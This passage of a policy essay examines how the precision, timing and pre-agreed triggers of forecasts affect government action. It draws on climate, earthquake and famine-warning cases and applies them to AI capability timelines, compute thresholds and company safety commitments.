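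The second experiment, with 156 students, came closer to measuring use. Each student played the manager of a water utility on Lake Erie, where toxic algal blooms threaten the drinking water, and chose one of five levels of investment in protection. Spending too much would take money from other city programmes, and the city would have to borrow when the blooms came if it spent too little. Several days later, a scientist explained in person, by live webinar or in a recording how climate change might affect the blooms, and the students chose again.

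Most students stuck to their original choice, and the form of contact made no detectable difference to whether they changed it. Students in the meeting noticed more interaction and found the scientist more engaging, so the treatment worked as intended, but it didn't affect how credible, understandable or relevant they found the information overall. The one exception was that students who watched the recording thought rainfall projections from climate models fitted the decision less well than the other students did. Rainfall was the more uncertain part of the science, and Lemos and colleagues suggest that people may need more contact when the information is uncertain. That is plausible, and if right, it would apply strongly to AI. But they compared the groups on many measures, so this one difference could be due to chance.

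The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that meeting a scientist makes people trust a forecast or find it relevant. They are a much weaker test of long relationships, because the students met the scientist only once, whereas the water managers in the Pacific Northwest who came to trust climate models had followed the models' development. No one's water supply depended on the students' decisions, either. And because all the students received a competent explanation prepared for their decision, the experiments compared ways of delivering a tailored forecast and can't show whether tailoring itself makes a difference.

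Field evidence from farmers is more favourable. Anthony Patt, Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata (2005) studied subsistence farmers in Zimbabwe, some of whom had attended short workshops on the seasonal rainfall forecast. In *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers in Zimbabwe*, they report that workshop attendees were significantly more likely to use the forecast than farmers who had heard it in other ways, such as on the radio. Farmers who reported changing their methods because of the forecast also had better harvests, relative to their usual ones, than those who did not.

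This study measured something closer to real use than the Michigan experiments did, although it relied on farmers' own reports. It also measured whether farmers benefited from using the forecasts, which almost no study of policymakers has done. A farmer who hears that the rains will probably be poor can plant a drought-tolerant crop on her own land that season, without any ministry's agreement, and her family eats the harvest. Workshops may work well for people in her position because the main thing they lacked was an understanding of the forecast. An official who understands a forecast may still have no budget or authority to act on it, and no reason to risk her reputation on it.

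### Officials and AI forecasts

None of these studies gave officials a forecast of AI capabilities, and no experiment that did so is widely known. Such an experiment would not be very hard to run. Researchers could give several hundred officials a forecast and ask them to set a retraining budget, randomly varying whether the forecast came with the forecaster's accuracy scores and whether it covered AGI or jobs in the official's own region. The choices would be hypothetical, as in the experiments on national security professionals, but the experiment would test both accuracy and fit.

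The nearest evidence is a survey reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which covered 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The survey asked what they expected from AI between 2025 and 2050, which policies they favoured and how prepared they felt, but not whether they had read any forecasts.

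Of the local officials surveyed, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Those who felt inadequately informed may have wanted forecasts, or they may have wanted legal advice or an explanation of how the technology works. And 57% of the officials thought their local government was unlikely to have to make policy on AI in the next few years, so even a very accurate forecast would not have fit a decision they expected to make.

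Many of these officials already had the expectations that a forecast of job losses might have given them. Some 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own communities, while 17% expected it to increase them, and 76% thought retraining opportunities would be a good policy for the country. Most had formed these views without feeling well informed.

The survey also gives a reason to doubt that changing people's expectations would change policy much. Democrats and Republicans had similar views of most of AI's risks and benefits but differed on what to do about them. In 2023, 84% of Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI, compared with 68% of Republicans, and Democrats consistently showed more support for specific measures. An official could fully accept a forecast about jobs in her own town and still oppose the programme because of what she thinks governments should do.

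## How precise about time a forecast must be

People who ask about AI forecasts usually want a date, but policymakers already use earthquake forecasts that don't give one. Seismologists estimate how often the ground in a town is likely to shake with a given force, not when the next large earthquake will hit. They publish these estimates as hazard maps, and many governments write them into their building regulations. Eurocode 8, the European standard for building in earthquake zones, recommends that ordinary buildings should not collapse in shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years.

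If the chance in each year is *q*, the chance of 50 years without such shaking is (1 − *q*)⁵⁰. Setting this to 0.90 gives

*q* = 1 − 0.90^(1/50) ≈ 0.0021,

or about one year in 475, which engineers call a return period of 475 years. The name misleads people into expecting one such earthquake every 475 years. In fact a town has about a 63% chance of at least one in any stretch of 475 years, and it could have two in a decade.

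A builder needs to know whether an earthquake is likely before the building is demolished, but not in which year. She chooses the strength of the columns once, before anyone moves in, and would choose the same columns for an earthquake in year 3 or year 43. The town's fire chief would benefit from knowing the day, because he can evacuate people for a night but not for 50 years.

Earthquake hazard maps work partly because seismologists have long records of past earthquakes and can often treat the yearly chance as constant. AI forecasters have no comparable records and can't assume a constant chance. Still, some AI policies, like strong columns in a building, help whenever the event comes. Suppose that a system for reporting AI incidents would cost 2 units over twenty years and would prevent losses of 40 units if a serious incident occurred in that time. The system is worth having if the chance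 of such an incident over the twenty years is above 5%, so policymakers don't need a forecast of which year it will happen.

### Decisions tied to a calendar

A farmer has to plant in a particular month, so she needs a different kind of forecast from the builder's. The National Research Council points out that a seasonal forecast helps farmers only if it arrives before they choose their crops or the size of their herds. More lead time doesn't always help. In much of South Asia, farmers can't begin any work before the monsoon arrives, so most of them would gain nothing from knowing the date months ahead.

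Farmers in Ceará, a poor and drought-prone state in north-east Brazil, had more options. When the state's meteorologists forecast a drought for 1992, the government distributed seeds that tolerate dry conditions, told farmers when to plant, and hurried to finish a dam. The governor toured the countryside to vouch for the forecast. Rainfall was 27% below normal, and the harvest was about 82% of the region's average. In 1987, when rainfall was similarly low but the government made no such effort, the harvest was about 15.5% of the average. The forecast probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since farmers could also get subsidies much more easily in 1992.

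Researchers who study reservoirs and farms use a *decision calendar* to find out which forecasts could help. They ask a manager to list the decisions she makes during a normal year, with the month of each decision and the period it covers. Then they check which forecasts she could have by that month. For an invented reservoir fed by melting snow, the calendar might look like this:

| Decision | When she makes it | Weather that matters |
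|---|---|---|
| How much water to keep from last year | October | Snow from November to March |
| How much to promise farmers | March | Rain and melting from April to July |
| How much space to leave for floods | Every few days in spring | The next week |

A December forecast of winter snow is two months late for her first decision. It isn't much use for the second, because by March she can measure the snow on the ground. For the third, she needs an ordinary weather forecast. A scientist who knew only that she "needs information about snow" could easily spend years improving the December forecast.

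Evidence from Europe suggests that bad timing limits the use of seasonal climate forecasts but is not the main obstacle. *Barriers and enablers to the use of seasonal climate forecasts amongst organisations* (Bruno Soares and Dessai, 2016) draws on 75 interviews in 2013 and 2014 with organisations in fields such as energy, transport, water and tourism. Of the 50 that did not use seasonal forecasts, 14 mainly blamed poor reliability, 10 said the forecasts weren't relevant to their work, and 7 didn't know what was available. Only one blamed timing. It planned its work about a year and a half ahead, so a forecast that arrived two months before the season was no help. A couple of the organisations that did use the forecasts also complained that they came too late, and another said that three-month averages didn't fit its computer models.

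Timing might have come up more often if the forecasts had been better, because an organisation that thinks a forecast is unreliable has little reason to work out whether it arrives in the right month. Seasonal forecasts are weak for Europe, and some European companies used them only for clients in the tropics, where they are more accurate. Half of the 25 users just kept the forecasts in mind, and only one was building them into its operational model.

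### Matching the action to the forecast

Forecasters who look further ahead usually have to accept less accuracy or less precise timing. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until, after about two weeks, a weather forecast for a particular day is hardly better than the average for that date. Seasonal forecasters rely instead on things that change slowly, such as sea temperature. They can often say that a season is more likely than usual to be wet, but not which day it will rain.

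Disaster agencies that wait for an accurate forecast have little time left to act. The climate centre of the Red Cross and Red Crescent teaches a scheme called "ready, set, go", which sets a different action for each forecast range. The table below uses invented numbers for a flood that would do damage of 100 in a district. The last column is the cost of the action divided by the damage it would prevent.

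| Stage | Forecast | Chance of flood | Action | Cost | Damage prevented | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Three months ahead | 15% | Train volunteers and check plans | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Set | Two weeks ahead | 35% | Move supplies and alert volunteers | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Go | One or two days ahead | 80% | Evacuate | 20 | 40 | 50% |

When the chance of a flood is 15%, evacuating the district would be absurd, but training volunteers is already worth the cost. An agency that did nothing until the forecast reached 80% would find its volunteers untrained and its supplies still in the capital. Training can start on a vague early forecast because trained volunteers are useful whichever day the river rises.

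The labour official could already split her programme into cheap preparation now and enrolment once jobs are lost. A forecast as vague as "probably within fifteen years" may be enough for the preparation. This scheme would add a stage in between, when companies start to plan layoffs and she hires teachers.

But the scheme works only if forecasts become sharper as the flood gets closer and each stage leaves enough time for its action. Weather forecasters can confirm this from thousands of past storms, but AI forecasters have no comparable record, and their dates can still move by years when the event may be only a year or two away. The closest AI equivalent to a two-day forecast is a test of a finished model before its release.

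### How much lead time an AI trend gives

METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of how much warning governments would get. Suppose the best AI system can complete, half of the time, software tasks that take a person 16 hours, and officials want to be prepared when this horizon reaches 167 hours, about a working month. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/16 ≈ 10.4, which takes log₂(10.4) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

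The answer then depends on how long a doubling takes. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time for progress since 2024 at 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives an older and better-known figure of about seven months, the average over six years.

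| Process | Months |
|---|---|
| 16 hours to a working month, doubling every 89 days | 10 |
| The same, doubling every four months | 14 |
| The same, doubling every seven months | 24 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to taking effect | 22 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to its rules for general-purpose models | 51 |
| The official's retraining programme | 96 |

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of advanced models, in March 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the first of them are due to apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

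If European legislators had started on a similar law when models reached 16 hours, they would have been late at any of the three speeds, and a more precise forecast would only have shown them how late. New York's legislators would have been late at the two faster speeds but two months early at the slowest, so they would have needed to know which speed was right. Greater precision is worth seeking mainly when the time needed to act falls inside the forecasters' range.

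Legislators can also change a bill while they work on it. The Commission's original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them later. The 51 months therefore overstate how long the EU took to respond to these models, though a government can't count on already having a suitable bill in progress.

### How far the trend can be trusted

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so the calculation starts where the measurements become doubtful. METR added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

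*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the normal variation between people, could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then really be 7 or 37. If horizons double every four months, reaching one working month would take about 18 months from 7 hours, 14 from 16 and 9 from 37. A 10% error in the doubling time would change the 14-month wait by just over a month.

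Progress may also have been easier at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models covered most of that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend that includes those years may overstate how fast they can progress on longer tasks. Above 30 minutes, Fithian found that difficulty rises by nearly the same amount with each doubling, which is mildly reassuring for anyone extending the trend from 16 hours.

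Other forecasters expect each doubling to be faster than the last. This changes the forecast only slightly over a few doublings, but more over many. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month after 12 months instead of 14. Ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 40.

A horizon of a working month is harder to interpret. A computer can mark most of METR's tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a job that depends on judgement, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks there. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far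 more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This finding covers only a few months at one company, but it concerns real work, which is what the labour official wants to know about. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also admit that they don't know what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

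### How the arrival dates have moved

Forecasts of when AI will arrive have mostly moved earlier, sometimes by years within months:

| Source and milestone | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, high-level machine intelligence | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| AI Impacts survey, full automation of labour | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | About 2033 (early 2026) | October 2032 (July 2026) |
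| Daniel Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 (around the start of 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |

The first two rows come from AI researchers who answered similar questions a year apart. Their forecast moved from 2060 to 2047, and an official should be careful with a date that moves thirteen years in one year. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, though that doesn't explain this change.

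The last row is from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo leads the project, and his "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August he and his colleagues moved their forecasts slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This is a more demanding milestone, at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI.

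Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The strongest influence on them was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by then.

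They deserve credit for publishing that figure, which shows how badly the model had done, but it should also make readers less confident in the new date. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they had published quickly and warned of possible errors. METR thought the total speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also moved towards earlier dates, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when things take longer.

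For some officials, none of these changes mattered, because the retraining programme would not be ready until 2034, after every date that Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave. Sarma and colleagues similarly call the difference between 2027 and 2030 "of limited operational consequence". That is right for an eight-year programme but wrong for a law like New York's. If legislators had introduced such a law in January 2026, it would have applied from November 2027, well before 2030 but too late for most of 2027.

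### When a date slips

*AI 2027*, the scenario that the American vice-president said he had read, shows how a date can mislead people even if the forecasters never claimed to be sure of it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the events roughly followed Kokotajlo's median timeline when the team began writing. By the time they published, their medians were later. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

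The most likely year and the median can be quite far apart. Consider an invented forecaster who gives AGI these chances:

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

She considers 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but her median is in 2030, and she thinks there is a 77% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2027. If 2028 begins without AGI, that will be consistent with her forecast, but a minister who knew only the title of her scenario would think she had been wrong.

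Even careful readers can confuse the year in a scenario's title with the forecaster's median. Sarma and colleagues describe Kokotajlo as having moved "from ~2027 to ~2030" in late 2025, which compares the title year with a later estimate and overstates the change in his median. The projected dates have also moved earlier. At the 65% pace that he and Lifland calculated in February 2026, the events that the scenario set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. By July they put the pace nearer 75%, which gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. An official who dismissed the scenario in February because it was running late would have had to reconsider by November.

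There is little direct evidence on how a missed AI date affects officials' trust, but weather forecasting in the Brazilian state of Ceará is a cautionary example. In 1996 its meteorologists forecast more rain than usual and were wrong. The next year they delayed their forecast of the coming El Niño, the warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to the region, and farmers were reluctant to change their plans. The El Niño of 1997–98 was one of the strongest on record. The National Research Council also cites research showing that trust is easier to destroy than to build, and suggests that overconfident forecasts may do damage that later, more careful ones cannot repair.

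Forecasters could reduce the risk by leading with a probability, such as "23% by the end of 2027". Such a forecast can still be wrong, but it can't miss a deadline, because the forecaster never promised that the event would happen by then. It is also much less memorable, and *AI 2027* would probably have had far fewer readers with a probability in its title.

### Whether a nearer date moves people

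Many forecasters and campaigners assume that people will take AI more seriously if they think it is coming soon. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no date.

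*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) compared three groups who read forecasts with different dates with a fourth group who read none. According to the abstract, nearer dates generally did not increase concern about job losses or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining. Together, the three forecast groups were somewhat more concerned about unemployment than the fourth group, but they did not favour different policies.

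UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, of the three dates tested, only 2060 significantly increased people's worry about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than 2026. If so, a very near date could make a forecast less credible, which could offset the added urgency. But they did not measure how credible people found the dates, and with several outcomes measured for each date, one odd result could be due to chance.

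The participants were members of the public who read a short text, whereas an official might have a budget to plan and an adviser to question. A forecast of 2026 may also have seemed less plausible in March 2024 than a forecast of 2028 does now. The result is still discouraging for a minister who hopes that a near date will win votes for retraining. It does not show whether precision matters, because every group that read a forecast got a single year. A useful follow-up would give some people "2030" and others "probably between 2027 and 2040", then ask both groups again after the forecaster had changed his mind.

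### The time resolution that each policy needs

An official can save a lot of argument about dates by first asking how precise a date her decision needs.

| Policy | Time resolution needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, permanent testing staff | None, only a rough chance over many years | They have to be in place whenever something goes wrong |
| An eight-year retraining programme | About a decade | The choice is whether to start now or much later |
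| A new law on advanced models | Two to four years | Passing and applying it takes about that long |
| The budget for unemployment benefits | One year | The ministry sets the amount every year |
| Safeguards for a particular model | Weeks | They have to be ready before its release |

Kokotajlo's dates and the Metaculus date are reasons to start the retraining programme now, while the researchers' date of 2047 is a reason to wait. However, all of these dates are for AI capabilities, not job losses.

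Timing is hardest for a new law. If legislators introduced one in November 2026 and it moved as fast as New York's, it would apply from September 2028. That would be too late if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, and four years early if general AI arrives when Metaculus users expect. Legislators therefore need the precision that forecasters have found hardest to provide. They could shorten the wait by drafting the law now and leaving the technical thresholds to an agency that can change them quickly.

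No AI forecast is precise enough for the benefits budget. The finance ministry would do better to write a rule that raises the budget automatically when unemployment passes a certain level.

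## Whether triggers agreed in advance bring earlier action

A trigger sets a threshold and a response in advance, such as raising a budget once unemployment passes a fixed level. Because people agree on both while the danger is still hypothetical, they don't have to argue about them when it arrives. If officials delay because they could be blamed for acting too soon, a trigger should help, since they have less to fear from a false alarm when they are following a rule their minister signed.

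Humanitarian agencies have tested this idea in practice, and Somalia in 2011 shows what they hoped to avoid.

### Somalia's warnings

In August 2010 FEWS NET, the American famine warning service, forecast poor rains in East Africa because of a developing La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) traces how its updates grew more alarming. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) describes 11 months of warnings, including a specific warning of famine in March 2011. Bailey counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings over the period. Yet the amount donors gave, and even the amount aid agencies requested, hardly changed until the UN declared a famine.

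| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | First forecast of poor rains |
| March 2011 | Specific warning of famine |
| May to August 2011 | Deaths peak at about 30,000 a month above normal |
| 20 July 2011 | UN declares famine in two regions; donors have given $309 million |
| 20 August 2011 | Donors have given $625 million |

ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)* summarises a study that estimated 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, just over half among children under five. LSHTM's *Somalia famine worst in past 25 years* gives the dates of the peak in deaths. If people died at the peak rate from the start of May 2011, about 80,000 had died by the day famine was declared.

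A trigger tied to the March warning could have released money four months earlier, but money may not have been enough. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* concludes that agencies also lacked staff, access to the worst areas, the capacity to operate there, and legal protection. American anti-terrorism rules limited aid for areas held by an armed group, and officials spent months negotiating a licence that let agencies work around the rules. A trigger would therefore have had to cover the licence as well as the money. Officials settled the licence at about the same time as the UN declared the famine, so the declaration doesn't explain the whole jump in funding.

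### The later warnings of 2017 and 2022

Donors moved sooner in Somalia's next two crises. The Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* compares funding in the four months before each announcement with funding in the four months that began with the month of the announcement:

| Announcement | Before | After | Estimated excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
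| July 2011: famine declared | $94 million | $1,028 million | 258,000 |
| January 2017: famine projected | $202 million | $570 million | 45,000 |
| April 2022: risk of famine | $366 million | $1,107 million | 71,000 |

The last two death tolls come from Imperial College London's *Somalia drought may have caused more than 20,000 child deaths* and UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related “excess” deaths may have occurred*. The 2022 figure covers 30 months. The UN did not declare a famine in either crisis.

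The pattern suggests that earlier funding saved lives, especially since the drought of 2021–23 was the worst in 40 years. But the three crises differed in other ways, and Somalis also relied on relatives abroad and on their own ways of coping. According to DFID (2017), a review of Britain's 2017 response for its aid ministry, it is reasonable to give the aid part of the credit, but impossible to say definitively that it averted a famine.

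Steets, Sagmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Humanitarian Crisis in Somalia*, found that agencies had high-quality warnings and used them early to ask for help, but that even in 2022 significant extra funding took too long to arrive. The largest American contribution appears in the records for May 2022, although it drew on FEWS NET's messages from late 2021.

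No trigger forced donors to respond in Somalia in 2017 or 2022. They seem to have acted partly because they remembered the 2011 famine there, and other countries have benefited less from that memory. The Feinstein International Center lists 16 famine declarations, warnings and similar findings between 2011 and 2022. Funding rose after seven and fell after nine. It rose after only three of the eight early warnings, and two of those three were about Somalia.

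### How anticipatory action works

Anticipatory action replaces the appeal for money with an agreement made beforehand. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, describe its three parts: a trigger based on a forecast, a plan that fixes what each agency will do, and money that a donor has already set aside. They studied a UN pilot along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, which used two triggers in July 2020:

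1. On 4 July, forecasters put the chance of a flood of a size expected about one year in five at more than 50%, with ten days' notice. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, began phoning poor households to check their details.
2. On 11 July, the five-day forecast put the river more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level. This released the money.
3. From 14 July, the agency sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to the mobile phone accounts of 23,434 households. On average the cash arrived seven days before the flood peaked locally.

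When a severe flood hit in 2019 without this arrangement in place, UN cash reached people 100 days after the peak. That is strong evidence that a trigger can speed up aid, though the agency still lost time on things it had not prepared. It aimed to help 40,000 households but had time to contract only one of 16 mobile payment companies, so it could not pay people without a working account at that company.

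### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that an agency tests a proposed drought trigger against the last 20 seasons. Five of them had droughts. The trigger would have activated six times, and a drought followed four of those activations:

| | Drought | No drought |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger activates | 4 | 2 |
| Trigger does not activate | 1 | 13 |

The *hit rate* is the share of droughts for which the trigger activated, 4/5 or 80%. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of activations not followed by a drought, 2/6 or 33%.

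If the agency lowers the threshold, the trigger might activate ten times and catch all five droughts. The hit rate rises to 100%, but the false-alarm ratio rises to 50%. If each activation costs 10, the agency pays 40 for four more activations and catches one more drought, so the lower threshold is better if acting early in a drought prevents losses of more than 40. The cost-loss rule gives the same result, because one in four of the extra activations is correct.

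False alarms in cash programmes waste relatively little because the money still goes to poor people, who can use it whatever the weather. An agency that evacuates a town or slaughters livestock gets much less benefit from a false alarm, so it should set a higher threshold for acting.

Twenty seasons are also a short record. With four hits in five droughts, the hit rate is 80%, but one more or one fewer hit would have made it 100% or 60%. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 28% to 99%. If an agency picks the threshold that best fits those 20 seasons, it should expect that threshold to do worse in the next 20.

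### What early cash achieved

Pople and colleagues could not randomly choose who got cash in Bangladesh. Instead they compared 6,803 households to which the agency sent money with 2,235 on the same lists that it couldn't pay because they had no working account with the right company:

| | No early cash | Early cash |
|---|---|---|
| Moved livestock to safety before the flood | 17% | 21% |
| Had an adult go a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
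| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Average life satisfaction, out of 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The data in the last two rows come from about three months after the flood. The difference in hunger is the most striking, but it is based on what a smaller group of households remembered five months later. By then the groups no longer differed in children's meals or life satisfaction, though adults who had received early cash were still eating better.

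The main weakness is that the two groups may have differed before the flood. Households that received cash had slightly more schooling, and Pople and colleagues had no earlier data on their income or assets. They also compared early cash with no cash, so they could not show that a payment before the flood did more good than the same payment a week after it. Each extra day of warning seemed to help a little, and an earlier draft, *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024), included this finding in its abstract. The effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the published version describes it as exploratory.

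The World Food Programme later ran a randomised trial in Nepal that compared giving households cash before a flood with giving it afterwards. Households that got the money early did better in the weeks before the others received theirs, which supports acting early but is weaker evidence of lasting benefits.

Good evidence of this kind is scarce. Pople and colleagues cite a review of 900 studies of humanitarian programmes. Only 31 of them evaluated impact, and eight of those concerned the emergency phase. Anticipation Hub's *Assessment of Drought & Anticipatory Action on Targeted Populations* describes interviews with 1,444 people who had received help from a $20 million pilot in Somalia. Interviews with recipients alone can't show how they would have fared without the help. The pilot was also tiny compared with the $2.3 billion in humanitarian aid that Somalia received in 2022. Donors have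 committed in advance to release small sums when a trigger is met, but it is unclear whether they would do so with large sums.

### The wrong maize in Malawi

A trigger can also fail when people most need it. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, sells governments drought insurance that pays out when a computer model estimates, from satellite rainfall data, that enough people will need help. Malawi paid nearly $5 million for cover in the 2015–16 season. A severe drought followed, the government declared an emergency in April 2016, and about 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model estimated that about 21,000 people were affected, too few to trigger a payment.

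ActionAid, a charity that criticised the scheme in *The Wrong Model for Resilience* (2017), says it went wrong because the model assumed that farmers were growing a slow-maturing maize. Many had switched to a faster-maturing variety that needed rain at different times. After the agency corrected this, it agreed to pay about $8 million, and the money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the emergency began.

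Even with the trigger, people had to use judgement. They had to notice that the result was absurd, find out why and persuade the insurer, which took longer than an ordinary appeal might have. They could do this because everyone could see the failed harvest. A faulty AI trigger would be harder to catch if only the developer's staff could observe the danger.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. Under his proposal, a developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a specific dangerous capability, and to delay releasing or developing the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon,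 the developer would have to prevent users from getting that guidance and thieves from stealing the model.

People can agree on a trigger without agreeing on when a model will meet it. Someone who expects that to happen in 2050 can sign the same commitment as someone who expects it next year, and should mind less, because he thinks he won't have to act on it for decades.

But the Bangladesh trigger was tied to a forecast, while an if-then commitment is usually tied to what a model can already do. The developer therefore has to set the trigger below the dangerous level of capability, to leave time to build safeguards. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a person 90 hours, and the safeguards take six months to build. If the developer starts work when models can complete 30-hour tasks, it has log₂(90/30) ≈ 1.6 doublings to prepare. That is 6.3 months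 if the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, which is just enough, but only 4.6 months if it doubles every 89 days. To decide where to set the trigger, the developer still needs a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

### Thresholds based on computing power

Governments have mostly used a cruder trigger, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and it is much harder to dispute than the result of a test of whether a model is dangerous.

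It doesn't measure danger, however, and the connection between the two weakens over time. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, though with a wide margin of error. At that rate, three years bring 4.5 halvings. A developer could then match the performance of a 10²⁵ model with

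10²⁵ / 2^4.5 ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations,

which is far below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to the training total.

Only a couple of known models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations when negotiators settled on it in December 2023, but Epoch AI counted more than 30 by the middle of 2025. Capable models could also fall below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly a third of that amount to train the model underlying R1, which rivalled leading American models on many reasoning tests. President Trump revoked the order containing the American threshold of 10²⁶ in January 2025, before any publicly known model had passed it.

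The EU anticipated some of the problems with a fixed compute threshold. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. These provisions make the rule more accurate, but they bring back the arguments that a simple number was supposed to avoid. Because compute alone can't reliably show which models are dangerous, a threshold probably works best for choosing which ones to examine more closely.

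### Company thresholds in 2026

AI companies have come closest to the commitments Karnofsky described. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted models into safety levels and committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

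Anthropic had a serious argument that if one company stops while less careful rivals continue, the world may end up with the same dangerous models and the company that stopped may have less influence. But this was already true when it made the pledge, and an if-then commitment is useful mainly when it is hard to keep. Donors who promised to fund famine relief only if other donors did too would be in much the same position. In Bangladesh, the UN had set the money aside before the flood, so nobody had to decide in July whether to honour the promise.

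OpenAI kept its thresholds and reached the highest of them. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. What followed took about seven months:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
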